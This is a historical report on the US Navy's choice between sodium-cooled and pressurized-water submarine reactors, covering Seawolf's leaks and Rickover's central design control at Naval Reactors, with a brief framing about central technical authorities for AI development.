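# The sodium-cooled Seawolf reactor, central design control in the US nuclear navy, and what it suggests for AI

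## Naval Reactors, its laboratories and the two submarine reactors

In the 1950s the United States Navy built two kinds of nuclear reactor to drive submarines. One, the pressurized-water reactor, carried heat out of the fuel with water kept under enough pressure not to boil. It first went to sea in January 1955 in USS Nautilus, the world's first nuclear submarine. The other used molten sodium, a metal that melts just below the boiling point of water, and went to sea two years later in USS Seawolf. The Navy gave up sodium after leaks in Seawolf's steam plant, and every American naval reactor since has been a pressurized-water reactor.

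A single government office, Naval Reactors, made that decision. Hyman Rickover, the naval engineer who built up the office, ran it until 1982. It still controls the design of the Navy's nuclear propulsion plants. Critics say it suppressed other designs and raised costs, while defenders say its control is the reason the fleet has been safe. The argument has some bearing on artificial intelligence (AI), because a government could create an office with similar powers over the companies that build AI models, which might limit the whole field to one way of building them.

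### How a reactor drives a ship

The fuel is uranium, and the useful part is the isotope uranium 235. When a neutron hits a uranium 235 nucleus, the nucleus can split. This process, called fission, releases heat and two or three neutrons, which can split more nuclei. Slow neutrons cause fission far more readily than fast ones, so most reactors contain a moderator, a material that slows neutrons. They also need a coolant, a fluid that flows past the fuel and carries the heat away.

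In Nautilus, water did both jobs. *Nuclear Navy 1946-1962* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1974) describes a plant with two separate loops. In the primary loop, pumps drive water between the fuel elements, through narrow channels inside a heavy steel vessel, and then through the tubes of a steam generator. High pressure keeps this water from boiling, since engineers at the time believed that bubbles would make a reactor harder to control. In the steam generator, heat passes through the tube walls and boils the water in the secondary loop. The steam drives a turbine that turns the propeller, then condenses and returns to be boiled again. All the radioactivity is meant to stay in the primary loop, behind shielding, so that the crew can work next to the turbine.

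Seawolf had the same chain of parts but used sodium in the primary loop. Sodium does little to slow neutrons, so the designers put beryllium around the fuel as a moderator and ran the reactor on neutrons of intermediate speed.

Sodium's great attraction was that it stays liquid at temperatures where water would need enormous pressure to do so. It also conducts heat very well. Hotter coolant makes hotter steam, and a heat engine can turn at most a fraction 1 − T(cold)/T(hot) of its heat into work, with both temperatures in kelvin. For example, with a condenser at 300 kelvin, the ceiling is 40 percent for steam at 500 kelvin and 50 percent for steam at 600 kelvin (these are round numbers, not those of either plant). To get more work from the steam, the sodium plant had superheaters, which are additional heat exchangers that raise steam above its boiling temperature. Low pressure also meant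 lighter and cheaper piping and vessels. Because liquid sodium is a metal, a magnetic field can push it along, so the pumps needed no moving parts or seals. According to *Seawolf Tries Sodium* (Davis, 2017), these pumps used a quarter of the power of the main coolant pumps in the rival design, and some people at first thought sodium the better choice.

The engineers knew sodium's drawbacks before they built anything. Sodium reacts violently with water, and only a thin metal wall separates the two in a steam generator. Neutrons turn some of the sodium into sodium 24, which gives off very penetrating gamma rays and loses half its radioactivity in about fifteen hours, so nobody could enter the reactor compartment for many hours after a shutdown. Sodium also freezes in the pipes of a cold plant unless it is heated. It was the more advanced choice in that it promised a better steam plant, but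 it was at a disadvantage on fuel from the start. In 1948, when uranium 235 was very scarce, Rickover estimated that the amount needed for one or two intermediate-neutron reactors might power as many as six reactors running on slow neutrons. The summary in NR-HA's *S1G/S2G Liquid Sodium Reactor* (NR-HA is the Naval Reactors Historical Association, a private group that supports people who have worked at the office) adds that intermediate neutrons are less efficient at causing fission, which offset the gain from hotter steam.

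### Rickover, his office and the two laboratories

Rickover was born in Poland in 1900, came to New York as a child, entered the Naval Academy in 1918 and in 1937 became an engineering duty officer, a specialist in designing and maintaining ships (Touran, 2020, *Nuclear Reactor Development History*). During the Second World War he ran the electrical section of the Bureau of Ships, which designed and built the Navy's ships. In 1946 the Navy sent him to the nuclear laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to learn about reactors. He left convinced that building a nuclear submarine was a job for engineers, and that the Navy could have one within a few years if it spent enough. His chief, Admiral Earle Mills, long hesitated to put him in charge because he expected Rickover to insult people and embarrass the Navy. Mills gave him the job in July 1948, after milder methods had failed.

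Naval Reactors was part of both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission because of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act gave the Commission, a new civilian agency, exclusive authority over nuclear research and development, so the Navy could not build a reactor by itself. In the Navy's Bureau of Ships, the group was Code 390 (Code 1500 in some later records), and from early 1949 the same people were also the Commission's naval reactors branch. Rickover took full advantage of this arrangement. He could write to the Navy as a Commission official, then draft the Navy's favorable reply for an admiral to sign.

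Naval Reactors set the goals and specifications for the reactor plants and chose the type of reactor each contractor would develop. Rickover wanted to see detailed designs, backed by engineering analysis, before he authorized purchase orders and subcontracts, so a design he disliked did not get built. In principle, his engineers could question, object and suggest but could not give a contractor a direct order, and the contractor stayed responsible for the work. Hewlett and Duncan concede that suggestions and orders were often hard to tell apart, and that the office sometimes settled on an answer and then turned down proposals until the contractor offered it. This report uses "central technical authority" to mean an office of this kind, a single government body with its own engineers that can approve or reject the designs of every contractor in a field. In the 1950s the office's authority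 did not extend to the hulls, which the Bureau of Ships designed, and only the Navy's leadership and Congress could authorize a submarine.

The Bettis laboratory existed because of this office. Rickover had persuaded the president of Westinghouse, Gwilym Price, that the company should not leave nuclear power to its rival General Electric. Westinghouse signed a contract with the Commission in December 1948, set up a separate atomic power division to work only on the submarine reactor, and moved it into the hangars of an old airfield outside Pittsburgh. The contract covered the company's costs plus a fixed fee, about $122,000 on an estimated $2.4 million for the first full year, and specified little of the work. This suited Rickover, who cared more about day-to-day technical direction than about a contract's wording.

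General Electric ran Knolls, near Schenectady, New York, for the Commission. The laboratory's first duty was to support Hanford, the plant in Washington State that made plutonium for bombs. Physicists shaped the laboratory's culture, and their favorite project was a reactor for civilian electricity. When the Navy work arrived in 1950, Rickover got technical charge of only the submarine project, while another branch of the Commission directed the laboratory as a whole. General Electric regarded him as one customer among many, and a long quarrel over control followed.

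### Where the two lines came from

The Navy was interested in sodium before it contracted for a sodium reactor. By July 1947 it had promised General Electric more than $2 million over two years for Project Genie, a study of heat transfer by liquid metal. Rickover had proposed that year that the company build a liquid-metal-cooled reactor, first for a small surface ship and then for a submarine. Touran says Rickover preferred sodium at first for its efficiency and silent pumps.

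The idea of using water came from Oak Ridge, where the physicist Alvin Weinberg suggested it in 1946. Touran gives two reasons for it. Neutrons travel only a fifth as far in water as in graphite, the usual moderator of the time, so the reactor could be small enough for a submarine, and naval engineers already knew how to handle water. By the end of 1947, Rickover thought the idea was promising.

Rickover and Mills then spent much of 1948 fighting the Commission for parallel development, paying for two or more rival designs at once until tests show which works. The Commission wanted its Argonne laboratory near Chicago to study water, gas and liquid metal on paper and pick the best before anyone built anything. The Navy answered that the wartime bomb project had succeeded by trying several routes at once, and that only building and running a reactor would show whether it was practical. Rickover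 thus insisted on alternatives early on, though critics accuse him of shutting them out.

Rickover was less patient about the choice of coolant for any one contractor. In March 1949, six months before Argonne was due to finish a first comparison of reactor types, he asked the laboratory which type it would choose if it had to choose that day. Its director, Walter Zinn, replied that water looked the most promising on existing knowledge, and that settled the matter for Argonne and Westinghouse before the comparison was finished. Hewlett and Duncan call this forcing a decision, and approve of it because it turned a research program into an engineering one. A third company, Allis-Chalmers, studied gas cooling, but this had lapsed as a submarine project by the summer of 1950.

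The sodium submarine reactor grew out of the Commission's civilian project at Knolls. General Electric had been designing a sodium-cooled "power breeder", a reactor meant to produce electricity while making more nuclear fuel than it burned. The company had offered in 1948 to base a submarine reactor on it, and Rickover had warned Mills that the Navy might be buying a "white elephant". By early 1949 General Electric knew the design had little chance of breeding. In March 1950 the Commission declined to authorize building the breeder. In April it accepted a company proposal to keep about half of Knolls's technical staff, some hundred people, on work for Hanford and move the rest to a sodium-cooled submarine prototype.

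Accounts differ on why the civilian reactor project ended. Davis, relying on Rickover's 1957 testimony to Congress, says the program ran into budget trouble and became a Navy project so that it could continue. He dates Project Genie from that change, in 1950. Hewlett and Duncan, who worked from the Commission's files, date Genie to 1947, and their dates are safer to use. They say the reactor was dropped mainly because it threatened the Commission's production work, which for General Electric meant making plutonium at Hanford. The reactor was meant to be a breeder but could not breed, which had already weakened the case for it, and one of the Commission's physicists doubted that it was worth the uranium, staff and money. In both accounts, the sodium-cooled submarine reactor grew partly out of a team and a design whose original purpose had failed. Rickover had also been trying to bring General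 Electric into the submarine project since 1947, and he wanted a second design in case the first one failed.

Each line then had a full-size prototype on land, built inside a section of submarine hull, and a matching plant for a ship. In the designations the Navy later adopted, S stands for submarine and the last letter stands for Westinghouse or General Electric.

| | Water line | Sodium line |
| --- | --- | --- |
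| Laboratory | Bettis (Westinghouse) | Knolls (General Electric) |
| Coolant | pressurized water | liquid sodium |
| Moderator | water | beryllium |
| Neutrons | slow | intermediate |
| Prototype on land | S1W, Idaho | S1G, West Milton, New York |
| Plant at sea | S2W, in Nautilus | S2G, in Seawolf |
| Name in early records | Submarine Thermal Reactor, Marks I and II | Submarine Intermediate Reactor, Marks A and B |

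Rickover started on the ships before the prototypes had run. He had set himself a deadline of January 1, 1955 for having a nuclear submarine ready to leave the yard, and he could meet it only by designing and building prototype and ship at the same time. The Navy's ship designers thought this was risky, because any flaw in a prototype would also appear in the submarine, by which time it would be expensive to change.

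That date also determined which reactor Nautilus got. When President Truman signed the bill authorizing the first nuclear submarine in August 1950, Westinghouse had been working on the water-cooled reactor for about twenty months, while General Electric had barely organized its sodium-cooled project. The water-cooled reactor would be ready first, so it went into the first submarine, and the sodium-cooled reactor would go into the second. Neither plant existed yet, so the choice did not rest on a test of one against the other. S1W first sustained a chain reaction in March 1953. NR-HA gives June 1953 as the end of construction for S1G, but that was the target in the August 1950 schedule. According to Davis, the hull section for the prototype went into its containment sphere only in March 1954.

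### What is in dispute, and who tells the story

Whether water was the right choice for submarines is a separate question from whether sodium, and the coolants that never reached a ship, got a fair hearing from an office that both ran the contest and judged it. An office may pick the better or the worse design whether or not the contest was fair.

A third possibility is lock-in, in which a technology stays dominant, whether or not it is the best, because switching has become too costly or nobody tries its rivals any more. The US Navy has used only pressurized-water reactors for more than sixty years, which is equally consistent with lock-in and with water being the best coolant for the job. For AI, the question is whether a central technical authority would lock in one approach, such as one training method or one way of monitoring models, and whether that would make AI safer or more dangerous.

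The main sources on the Navy's side were not written independently of it. Hewlett and Duncan were historians employed by the Atomic Energy Commission. From 1962 on, Rickover urged the Commission's historians to write about his program, and he opened his files and his contractors' files to them. They would choose the scope and content, and he could review the manuscript only for secrets and factual errors. They say that he kept to these terms and saw nothing until they had finished. But they began by wondering whether he had a "magic formula" that others could use, and their main goal was to define his approach, so the book starts from his success. It also stops at the end of 1962, before his long fights with the Defense Department, and leaves out engineering detail that was still secret. Its dates and documents deserve more trust than its judgments of the people Rickover defeated. The main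 critical biography, *Rickover* (1982) by Norman Polmar and Thomas Allen, has the opposite problem, because they wrote it against his wishes and without the access he gave the Commission's historians.

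## The sodium-cooled reactor in Seawolf and why it was dropped

In November 1956, Rickover decided to take the sodium plant out of Seawolf, about three months before the ship finished its first sea trials. Even so, the ship then ran on sodium for almost two years. Most of the trouble came from the heat exchangers in which hot sodium boiled water.

### How the plant worked

The circuit began in the core, where sodium flowed past the fuel and carried off the heat, while the surrounding beryllium partly slowed the neutrons. According to GlobalSecurity.org's article *S1G*, the prototype used uranium dioxide fuel in stainless steel cladding, enough for 900 hours at full power, or about 37 days. The cladding could reach 900°F (about 480°C).

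The moderator was almost certainly beryllium, although Loewen (2012), in *The USS Seawolf Sodium-Cooled Reactor Submarine*, a talk he gave as president of the American Nuclear Society, says it was carbon. Hewlett and Duncan, who had the Commission's files, describe the beryllium and add that the project had to obtain substantial quantities of it for the sodium prototype.

Electromagnetic pumps drove the sodium around the loop. Liquid sodium conducts electricity, so passing a current through it across a magnetic field pushes it along the pipe. The operators changed the flow by changing the voltage. Sailors had nothing inside the pumps to lubricate and nothing to adjust after installation, according to the Navy's 28-page manual, which Loewen quotes. He reports no failures, so the pumps, which were among the plant's most novel components, seem to have worked well.

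The hot sodium went next to the steam generators. In an ordinary steam generator a single metal wall separates the hot fluid from the water. With sodium on one side, a pinhole in that wall starts a reaction,

2Na + 2H₂O → 2NaOH + H₂

which releases a lot of heat, gives off hydrogen (itself explosive when mixed with air) and leaves caustic soda, which can crack steel. The engineers at Knolls therefore put one tube inside another and filled the gap between them with a third fluid. Sodium flowed inside the inner tube and water boiled outside the outer one. Both walls had to fail before sodium could touch water, and the third fluid would show when only one had failed. In the prototype this fluid was mercury. If mercury turned up in the sodium, the inner wall had a hole in it. If steam turned up in the mercury, the hole was in the outer wall.

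In Seawolf the third fluid was an alloy of sodium and potassium, which reacts with water at least as violently as sodium does. Two walls still separated the radioactive sodium from the water, but only the outer wall separated the alloy from the water. A hole in that wall was therefore much more serious than it had been with mercury in the gap.

The sources disagree on some of these details. According to *S1G*, the prototype also used the sodium-potassium alloy. Hewlett and Duncan's version is more plausible, because mercury in the sodium revealed the prototype's first steam generator leak. Leighton (1961), a naval officer who had worked on the electrical systems of Seawolf's plant, recalled in his lecture *Naval Nuclear Power Program* that the project used sodium, the alloy and mercury "in one place or another". Loewen describes a separate loop of liquid metal between the reactor's sodium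 and the steam. Many civilian sodium plants have such a loop, but it differs from a double-walled tube.

Steam from the generators went on to the superheaters, which also had double-walled tubes. There it took up more heat from the sodium before going to the turbines. During construction, engineers worked out that the superheater drums had to be 48 inches across instead of 36, so the builders had to reroute the equipment around them.

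### What sodium asked of a ship

Sodium boils at about 1,630°F, which allowed hotter steam and lighter piping. Its drawbacks were mostly in maintenance.

Sodium melts at 208°F (NR-HA rounds this to 200°F), so the pipes needed heating whenever the reactor was off. Sodium also burns in air and can catch fire without a spark above roughly 300 to 400°F, well below the plant's operating temperature, so the loop had to stay free of oxygen. The prototype at West Milton sat inside a steel sphere 225 feet across, designed to contain a sodium fire, but a submarine could not be enclosed in such a sphere.

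The insulation was also expensive, and a Navy engineer later remarked that gold would have been cheaper if it had insulated well enough. Loewen describes workers carving the material, which resembled Styrofoam, to fit surfaces that were hard to reach.

Leighton also favors water because ships already make fresh water from the sea. If a water-cooled submarine has to dump its coolant, the crew can make more, while the crew of a sodium-cooled submarine has only the sodium it brought.

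The radioactivity of the sodium made all of this harder to repair. The activity of a radioactive substance after a time t is

A = A₀ × 2^(−t/T)

where A₀ is the activity at shutdown and T is the half-life. A thousandfold drop takes about ten half-lives, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In testimony to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1957, which Davis quotes, Rickover gave the half-life of activated sodium as 14.7 hours and that of activated water as about 8 seconds. Ten half-lives are then about 147 hours for sodium, or six days, and 80 seconds for water. A full day after shutdown, the sodium still has a third of its activity.

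Rickover also told the committee that sodium becomes 30,000 times as radioactive as water. If that figure is right, the sodium would need about fifteen half-lives, or nine days, to decay to the level of radioactivity that water has at shutdown.

These numbers somewhat understate the problem with water, because they leave out rust. Hot water slowly corrodes the metal around it, and the particles pass through the core, become radioactive and settle in pumps and pipes, where they stay radioactive much longer than the water does. Leighton explained that with enough of this material in the system, a mechanic might be able to work on a part for only three minutes, and a minor repair would take every mechanic in the shipyard. The designers of the water plant had to choose their metals with this in mind, but with sodium the long wait came from the coolant itself, so no choice of metal could shorten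 it.

### The leaks of 1955 and 1956

S1G first sustained a chain reaction on March 20, 1955 and produced useful power on May 18, according to *S1G*. Hewlett and Duncan agree that the plant was not ready to operate until that spring, about two years after the water prototype. NR-HA dates Seawolf's completion to November 1954, but this looks like another scheduled date, because the shipyard did not launch the hull until July 1955.

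The prototype began well. In June 1955 it ran at full power for the equivalent of more than 2,000 miles, matching a simulated Atlantic crossing that the water prototype had made earlier. In July General Electric connected it to a generator, which the sailors at the site called the "Publicity Turbine". The company sold the electricity to the local utility as the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission watched. This was the first commercial distribution of nuclear power, well before the water-cooled station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, was ready.

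That same month, mercury appeared in the sodium, a sign that one of the steam generators was leaking. By the end of the summer, each of the superheaters was leaking too. (Davis puts the first superheater leaks before July.) The operators could bypass the superheaters and accept less power, but they needed the steam generators. Knolls began an intensive search for the cause and for better components, and by January 1956 it had plugged the leaks well enough to run the prototype on both steam loops for the first time in six months.

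By then the schedule left no time to substitute new equipment before Seawolf's first trials. Electric Boat, the Connecticut shipyard, had launched the submarine on July 21, 1955 and was installing its machinery.

The yard fueled Seawolf in April 1956, and the plant ran well at low power in June and July. On August 19, with the ship tied to the dock, the crew brought the plant to full power. (Rickover later gave the date as August 20.) Some of the sodium-potassium alloy leaked. According to Hewlett and Duncan, the leak aggravated stress corrosion, in which chemical attack cracks metal under tension, and this caused two cracks in the steam piping and a leak in a superheater.

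Rickover told the committee that the leak was small, and that finding and fixing it took three months of round-the-clock work. For a few weeks it looked as if Seawolf might go to sea much later than planned.

The repair left the ship with less power. Workers plugged damaged tubes, which took away about 10 percent of the heat-exchange capacity, and bypassed the superheaters, which cost another 10 percent or so. Loewen also says the ship could use only 80 percent of its designed power. The effect on speed was smaller, because the power needed to push a ship through water rises roughly as the cube of its speed. If the plant gives 80 percent of full power, then

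speed = 0.80^(1/3) ≈ 0.93 of full speed.

Rickover said Seawolf made about 90 percent of her full speed. That is close enough for a rule of thumb, but 90 percent of full speed needs only 73 percent of full power, so he may have rounded the speed down, or the plant may have lost slightly more power than he said.

Loewen blames the leaks on the superheaters' steel, a stainless grade called 347, which he calls the ship's ultimate weakness. He says that Naval Research Laboratory reports on sodium's harmful effects on this steel were "somehow" missed during planning. His talk names no particular report, and he credits a member of Seawolf's first crew among his sources, so the claim needs better support. It is still consistent with the official account, since a leak of alloy could have done its damage by attacking a badly chosen steel. If so, another steel might have saved the superheaters, and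 their failure is weaker evidence against sodium than it first seems.

The water-cooled reactors also had trouble with stainless steel. Leighton said that in 1948 engineers kept finding that the published data on it were wrong, and in 1961 the program was still spending heavily on replacements because salt water could crack hot stainless pipe. But a small crack was more serious in the sodium plant. A leak of ordinary steam was a nuisance, while any leak in the wall around the reactive sodium had to be found before anyone could trust the plant again.

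Rickover had expected difficulties with sodium. In an early edition of the handbook on liquid metals that his office sponsored, he warned that many applications of "good design practice" had "proved dead wrong" and that only thorough testing would reveal a design's faults. Testing the prototype did reveal them, early enough to help with a later ship, but Seawolf had already been launched.

### Seawolf at sea

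Seawolf went to sea early in 1957 with makeshift repairs and no superheaters. NR-HA dates the first sea trials to January, and Hewlett and Duncan say the ship completed them in February. Both can be right if the trials ran from January into February. Loewen says sea trials began after the Navy commissioned the ship in March, which would make them a later set.

Seawolf's record was respectable. In September 1957 it steamed 6,331 nautical miles without stopping during NATO exercises, then surfaced off Rhode Island and took President Eisenhower for a short cruise. On August 7, 1958, it submerged and stayed under for sixty days, covering 13,761 nautical miles at an average of about 9.6 knots. The Navy gave the crew a commendation for showing that a submarine could do without the atmosphere for as long as a normal war patrol.

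Seawolf traveled 71,611 miles on sodium, apparently on a single core. The water-cooled Nautilus got 62,000 miles from its first core and 90,000 from its second. These distances don't show which core held more energy unless we also know how fast each ship traveled. If power rises as the cube of speed, the energy needed per mile rises as the square, so a ship at half speed can go about four times as far on the same fuel. Seawolf was also running without its superheaters, which Loewen thinks made it burn its fuel faster than it should have.

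Davis notes that nobody entered the reactor compartment in roughly two years of operation. This suggests that the pumps and pipes inside were reliable, but the radioactive sodium 24 in the coolant also gave the crew a strong reason to leave minor faults alone.

Seawolf went back to Electric Boat in December 1958 for its new water-cooled plant, the S2Wa, a variant of the one in Nautilus. (Loewen calls it the S3W, but that was the plant of Skate, the next submarine class.) The new plant fitted because the reactor compartment was far larger than the sodium plant had needed. The designers had made the compartment that size to maintain the hull's diameter and strength. The ship was ready for trials at the end of August 1960, and the Navy recommissioned it on September 30. The old reactor was sunk in 9,100 feet of water in the Atlantic off Delaware in 1959, according to a *Boston Globe* report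 that NR-HA cites. The sphere at West Milton got a water-cooled prototype for surface ships.

### Why Rickover gave up sodium

Hewlett and Duncan give three reasons why the sodium-cooled reactor was dropped. The leaks were an important factor, but the inherent limits of sodium systems were "even more persuasive". The third reason was that Nautilus had succeeded. If Nautilus had failed, it would have been imperative to solve Seawolf's steam generator problems. Bovey, in *S&T in the Naval Reactors Program, 1949-1959*, attributes the conversion to a series of maintenance problems caused directly by the coolant, while Loewen attributes it to the superheaters alone.

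The dates suggest that the leaks were not Rickover's only reason for replacing the reactor. He told the Commission early in November 1956 that he was taking steps to replace it. By his own account, the repair took three months from late August, so it was barely finished by then, if at all. If he had thought the leaks were the whole problem, he would have had some reason to wait for the sea trials, but he did not wait to see whether the repair would hold. It held for almost two years, though the reactor ran at reduced power.

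Rickover's stated reasons in 1956 applied to sodium plants in general. He wrote that they were expensive to build, complex to operate, slow to repair and "susceptible to prolonged shut down as a result of even minor malfunctions". The last reason has the best evidence, since a small leak had just kept the ship at the dock for months, and the decay calculation shows why another leak could do the same.

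The complaint about expense is the weakest, at least for construction. According to the accounts in the official history, the Commission spent $27.9 million building the sodium prototype and $27.3 million building the water prototype. The plant in Seawolf cost $18.3 million and the one in Nautilus $16.3 million. Sodium thus cost 2 percent more than water for the prototype and 12 percent more for the shipboard plant, and the water plants were the first of their kind too. These figures leave out research and later repairs, which may well have cost more for sodium.

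By March 1957 he was putting more weight on danger. None of the four complaints from 1956 is about safety, but he told the committee that although sodium might have advantages on shore, "it is too dangerous for a ship". Davis takes this to have been his main objection. He may have thought so all along, and focused on upkeep in the letter because it was about replacing a plant. An argument about danger also settles a matter before a congressional committee faster than a complaint about repair times.

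*S1G* lists a sodium fire among the reasons for replacing the plant, but this claim is probably a mistake. The article gives no date or place for a fire, and Hewlett and Duncan's account of the decision mentions only leaks. A fire would have been Rickover's best evidence in 1957, yet the testimony that Davis quotes is about a leak. In the August 1956 failure, the alloy between the walls escaped, but the radioactive sodium stayed contained.

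Rickover worried about a rare and very bad event in a closed hull full of people, and two uneventful years on one ship were too few to measure how rare it was. A warship also has to expect depth charges to explode nearby, which would put severe strain on a thin-walled tube. His judgment on this point rested on chemistry and on what submarines are for, so Seawolf's record could hardly have changed it either way.

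Rickover was open to a different coolant for civilian power. Bovey reports that when a congressman asked him in April 1957 which reactor he would most like to go into for that purpose, he answered "Gas cooled."

The success of the water plant explains more of the decision to drop the sodium reactor than the leaks or the danger do. Well before November 1956, it had settled which type of reactor later submarines would use. Electric Boat laid the keel of Skate, the first of the next submarine class, on July 21, 1955, the same day it launched Seawolf. By the time Seawolf's crew first took the plant to full power, the Navy had laid the keels of six more nuclear submarines, all designed for water-cooled reactors. Leighton says that work on Skate's reactor had started by 1953. The water prototype first ran that year, two years before the sodium prototype.

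Sodium cooling came too late to be adopted across the fleet. When Rickover wrote to the Commission, the remaining question was whether to keep paying for a second technology that served one ship. Keeping it meant separate training, spare parts and a prototype at West Milton for Seawolf alone. Once the Navy had a fleet of water-cooled submarines on order, even a sodium plant with sound steam generators would have had to be considerably better than a water-cooled one to justify that separate support.

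Leighton recalled that in 1950 many people who knew the program well expected sodium to be ready first, and many of them thought it would be the better plant. The water-cooled design had problems too. Shortly before its prototype started up in Idaho, a test loop in a Canadian reactor at Chalk River came out coated with an unidentified deposit. Engineers feared the same thing would happen in the prototype, and according to Leighton nobody ever explained the deposit. He joked that the prototype had an expected life of "several hundred hours plus or minus several hundred hours". It ran much longer than that, and sodium's promise then mattered less.

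Some of the delay in the sodium-cooled reactor may have had causes other than sodium. Hewlett and Duncan attribute part of it to Knolls, which they describe as slow to adopt the hard-headed engineering that Rickover's staff demanded. The laboratory's next submarine reactor supports this. Knolls began that project in 1953, settled on water cooling, and did not have a prototype running until August 1958. In 1955 Rickover thought the work so poor that he considered handing it to Bettis. Leighton, his project officer, believed Bettis could have built the plant sooner and for less money.

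Comparing Nautilus with Seawolf doesn't isolate the effect of the coolant, because the laboratories also differed. Bettis, which was set up for the job and run the way Rickover liked, built the water plant. Knolls, which was in the middle of a quarrel with him, built the sodium one. Nobody tried a sodium plant at Bettis or a first-generation water plant at Knolls, so we can't tell from the record how much of the two-year gap was due to the coolant and how much to the laboratory. Any laboratory would have had to deal with sodium's radioactivity and its reaction with water, but the missed deadline, and perhaps the choice of steel, were not inherent to the coolant.

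The Commission and its successors continued to research liquid metals for civilian breeder reactors, and the Soviet navy later sent lead-bismuth reactors to sea. The American navy dropped the idea quickly. In 1957, during Seawolf's first year of service, Rickover ordered the program's spare sodium core cut up, though it could in theory have gone into the ship for a second run.

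## The case for a single technical authority

After Seawolf, every reactor the US Navy sent to sea was cooled by water. Defenders of Naval Reactors see this as central control working as it should, because the office tried two plants, dropped the worse one and put its people and money into the better one. Their case has four premises.

1. Designs on paper always look better than designs that somebody has built.
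2. A ship's crew cannot live with a plant that a small fault can shut down for months.
3. One accountable body with its own engineers can refuse a contractor's bad design.
4. A standard plant lets training, spare parts and lessons spread through the fleet.

They conclude that a single technical body should decide which reactors go to sea, and that it should prefer designs that have already run.

Much of the evidence comes from *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (Duncan 1990). Duncan co-wrote the official history and wrote this sequel for the government too, drawing on conversations with Rickover. He clearly sides with Rickover, but he reports his opponents' objections in enough detail to test the case.

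### Paper designs and built ones

Rickover made the first argument in a memo of June 5, 1953, which Power Magazine's *Hyman Rickover on Nuclear Designs* quotes. He described an "academic" reactor as simple, small, cheap, light, quick to build and suited to many purposes. It needs very little development, and nobody is building it. A "practical" reactor is under construction and behind schedule. It is large, heavy, complicated and very expensive, and it needs an immense amount of work on apparently trivial items, especially corrosion.

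He gave two reasons for the difference. A designer working on paper can erase a mistake that a builder would have to live with in public. People with paper designs also have more time to write reports and give talks, and they speak confidently because they have not yet met the difficulties. Those who build reactors, he wrote, "speak less and worry more," so officials who don't know the technology hear mostly from the paper designers.

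When Rickover wrote this, the water-cooled prototype had been running for about two months and the sodium-cooled one was still under construction. The leaks of 1955 and 1956 fit his description well, and so do some of his own later projects. In 1954 the Defense Department asked for a small reactor for a small submarine, but the resulting submarine, Tullibee, was longer than the standard attack submarine of the day. Another prototype, which Naval Reactors planned to finish in 1963, first ran in September 1965, after manufacturing problems, a strike and a fire at a supplier.

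The best later example is a dispute over a fast attack submarine. In December 1967 James Nunan, an official in the Defense Department's research office, argued against the ship Rickover wanted. He thought that within two years the Navy could settle on one that was smaller, quieter, faster and far cheaper, with a smaller crew. These are nearly the same qualities the memo listed. The design his office circulated a month later needed two reactors of a type that had not yet been to sea, lighter gears, and a new version of a propeller arrangement that had already failed on another submarine. The Navy never built it, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. Rickover's ship became the Los Angeles class, though the Navy had to accept a shallower diving depth to reach its speed.

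The memo is sound as a warning about forecasts. It is much less help in choosing between designs, because every practical reactor starts out as an academic one. The water-cooled submarine reactor was a paper design in 1948. The memo offers no way to tell a good unbuilt design from a bad one except to build them, which supports parallel development at least as much as it supports a single authority.

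After 1956, the office mostly judged other coolants without building reactors to test them. Duncan reports that Knolls investigated a destroyer reactor cooled and moderated by an organic liquid, and that its expected advantages disappeared under study and experiment. Bettis studied gas cooling and a boiling-water reactor, which it thought had serious drawbacks for ships. A defender can reply that if paper studies make new designs look better than they are, a design that still looks worse should be rejected. That is a good reply when the design's supporters did the study, but Bettis had developed by building pressurized-water reactors, and its engineers had little reason to present a competing design favorably.

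### Small faults and long repairs

The main evidence for the second premise is that Seawolf spent three months at the dock after one small leak. Rickover gave the general reasoning in his 1982 testimony to Congress, which Duncan reprints as an appendix. A warship has to carry out its mission and come home after battle damage, so its plant must survive severe shock, run safely close to the crew, and be simple enough for the crew to repair at sea.

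The engineering principles in the testimony follow from this:

- Don't commit ships and crews to highly developmental systems.
- Build in enough spare equipment that the plant can ride out the failures that will inevitably occur.
- Make the plant stable enough that ordinary changes in power need little action from the operator.
- Rely on direct control by the operator more than on automatic control.
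- Use only materials with a record in the same kind of service.
- Run each new design first in a prototype on land, and train operators on real reactors, not simulators.
- Design to prevent accidents, not just to cope with them.

Rickover distrusted automation because he thought an automatic control could fail without anyone noticing, and that in a system vital to safety, such a failure could lead to a severe accident.

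He also had contractors build full-size mock-ups of each plant in wood and cardboard. He would stand in one for a long time, picturing how a sailor would have to move to reach and repair a part. The shipyard sent in welders in full gear to see whether they could do their jobs. This attention to repair was justified, since Seawolf's pipes and insulation had been hard to reach.

The office did not always follow its own principles. Its most important submarine plant, the S5W, had no prototype on land because Naval Reactors and Bettis thought the experience with Nautilus made one unnecessary. By the time the first S5W ship, Skipjack, went on trials in March 1959, shipyards had laid the keels of eleven more submarines that would use the plant. The trials were almost a year late because a supplier could not make coolant pumps to the required standard. The plant then ran faultlessly, but the office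 had taken the kind of risk that the 1982 list warns against.

The premise that sailors must be able to repair the plant is hard to disagree with. It rules out the sodium plant that Knolls built, and probably any plant whose coolant keeps people out of the reactor compartment for days, but it doesn't rule out every coolant except water. It also doesn't show that the Navy needed a central technical authority, since any competent buyer can insist that sailors be able to repair what it buys. The defenders need their third premise to show that the Navy needed such an authority.

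### Refusing a bad design

*Nine Rules for Managing Humans Managing Nuclear Reactors* (Yang, August 2025) reprints an article on management that Rickover wrote in 1979 for a magazine for federal managers. Rickover argued that when a program is split into parts or run by a committee, nobody is responsible for the whole. He wanted responsibility to rest with one identifiable person who knows the technical details, expects to stay in the job, and gets regular reports of problems in plain English.

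Duncan gives several examples of designs such a person could refuse. The Argonne laboratory proposed a reactor without enough surface to carry away its heat. Bettis proposed a control system too complicated to be reliable or easy to maintain. Other plans called for parts too light for the energy they had to transmit. An official without his own engineers might not have caught any of these flaws before paying for the work.

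In July 1962 a National Academy of Sciences panel sent the Navy a report questioning whether Naval Reactors was the right group to develop the next kind of reactor. Even so, the panel acknowledged that the office had often proved right when most experts disagreed with it.

Rickover could refuse a contractor partly because he had another to turn to. In 1959 Westinghouse moved several key people from Bettis to a new space laboratory without telling him. He protested to the Commission and to Congress, and the company reversed the move, but he still gave one of Bettis's main projects to Knolls, which took it up quickly. In 1965 he moved the lead design work for a new propulsion plant from Electric Boat to the Newport News shipyard, because he disliked depending on a single source and suspected some of Electric Boat's costs were too high.

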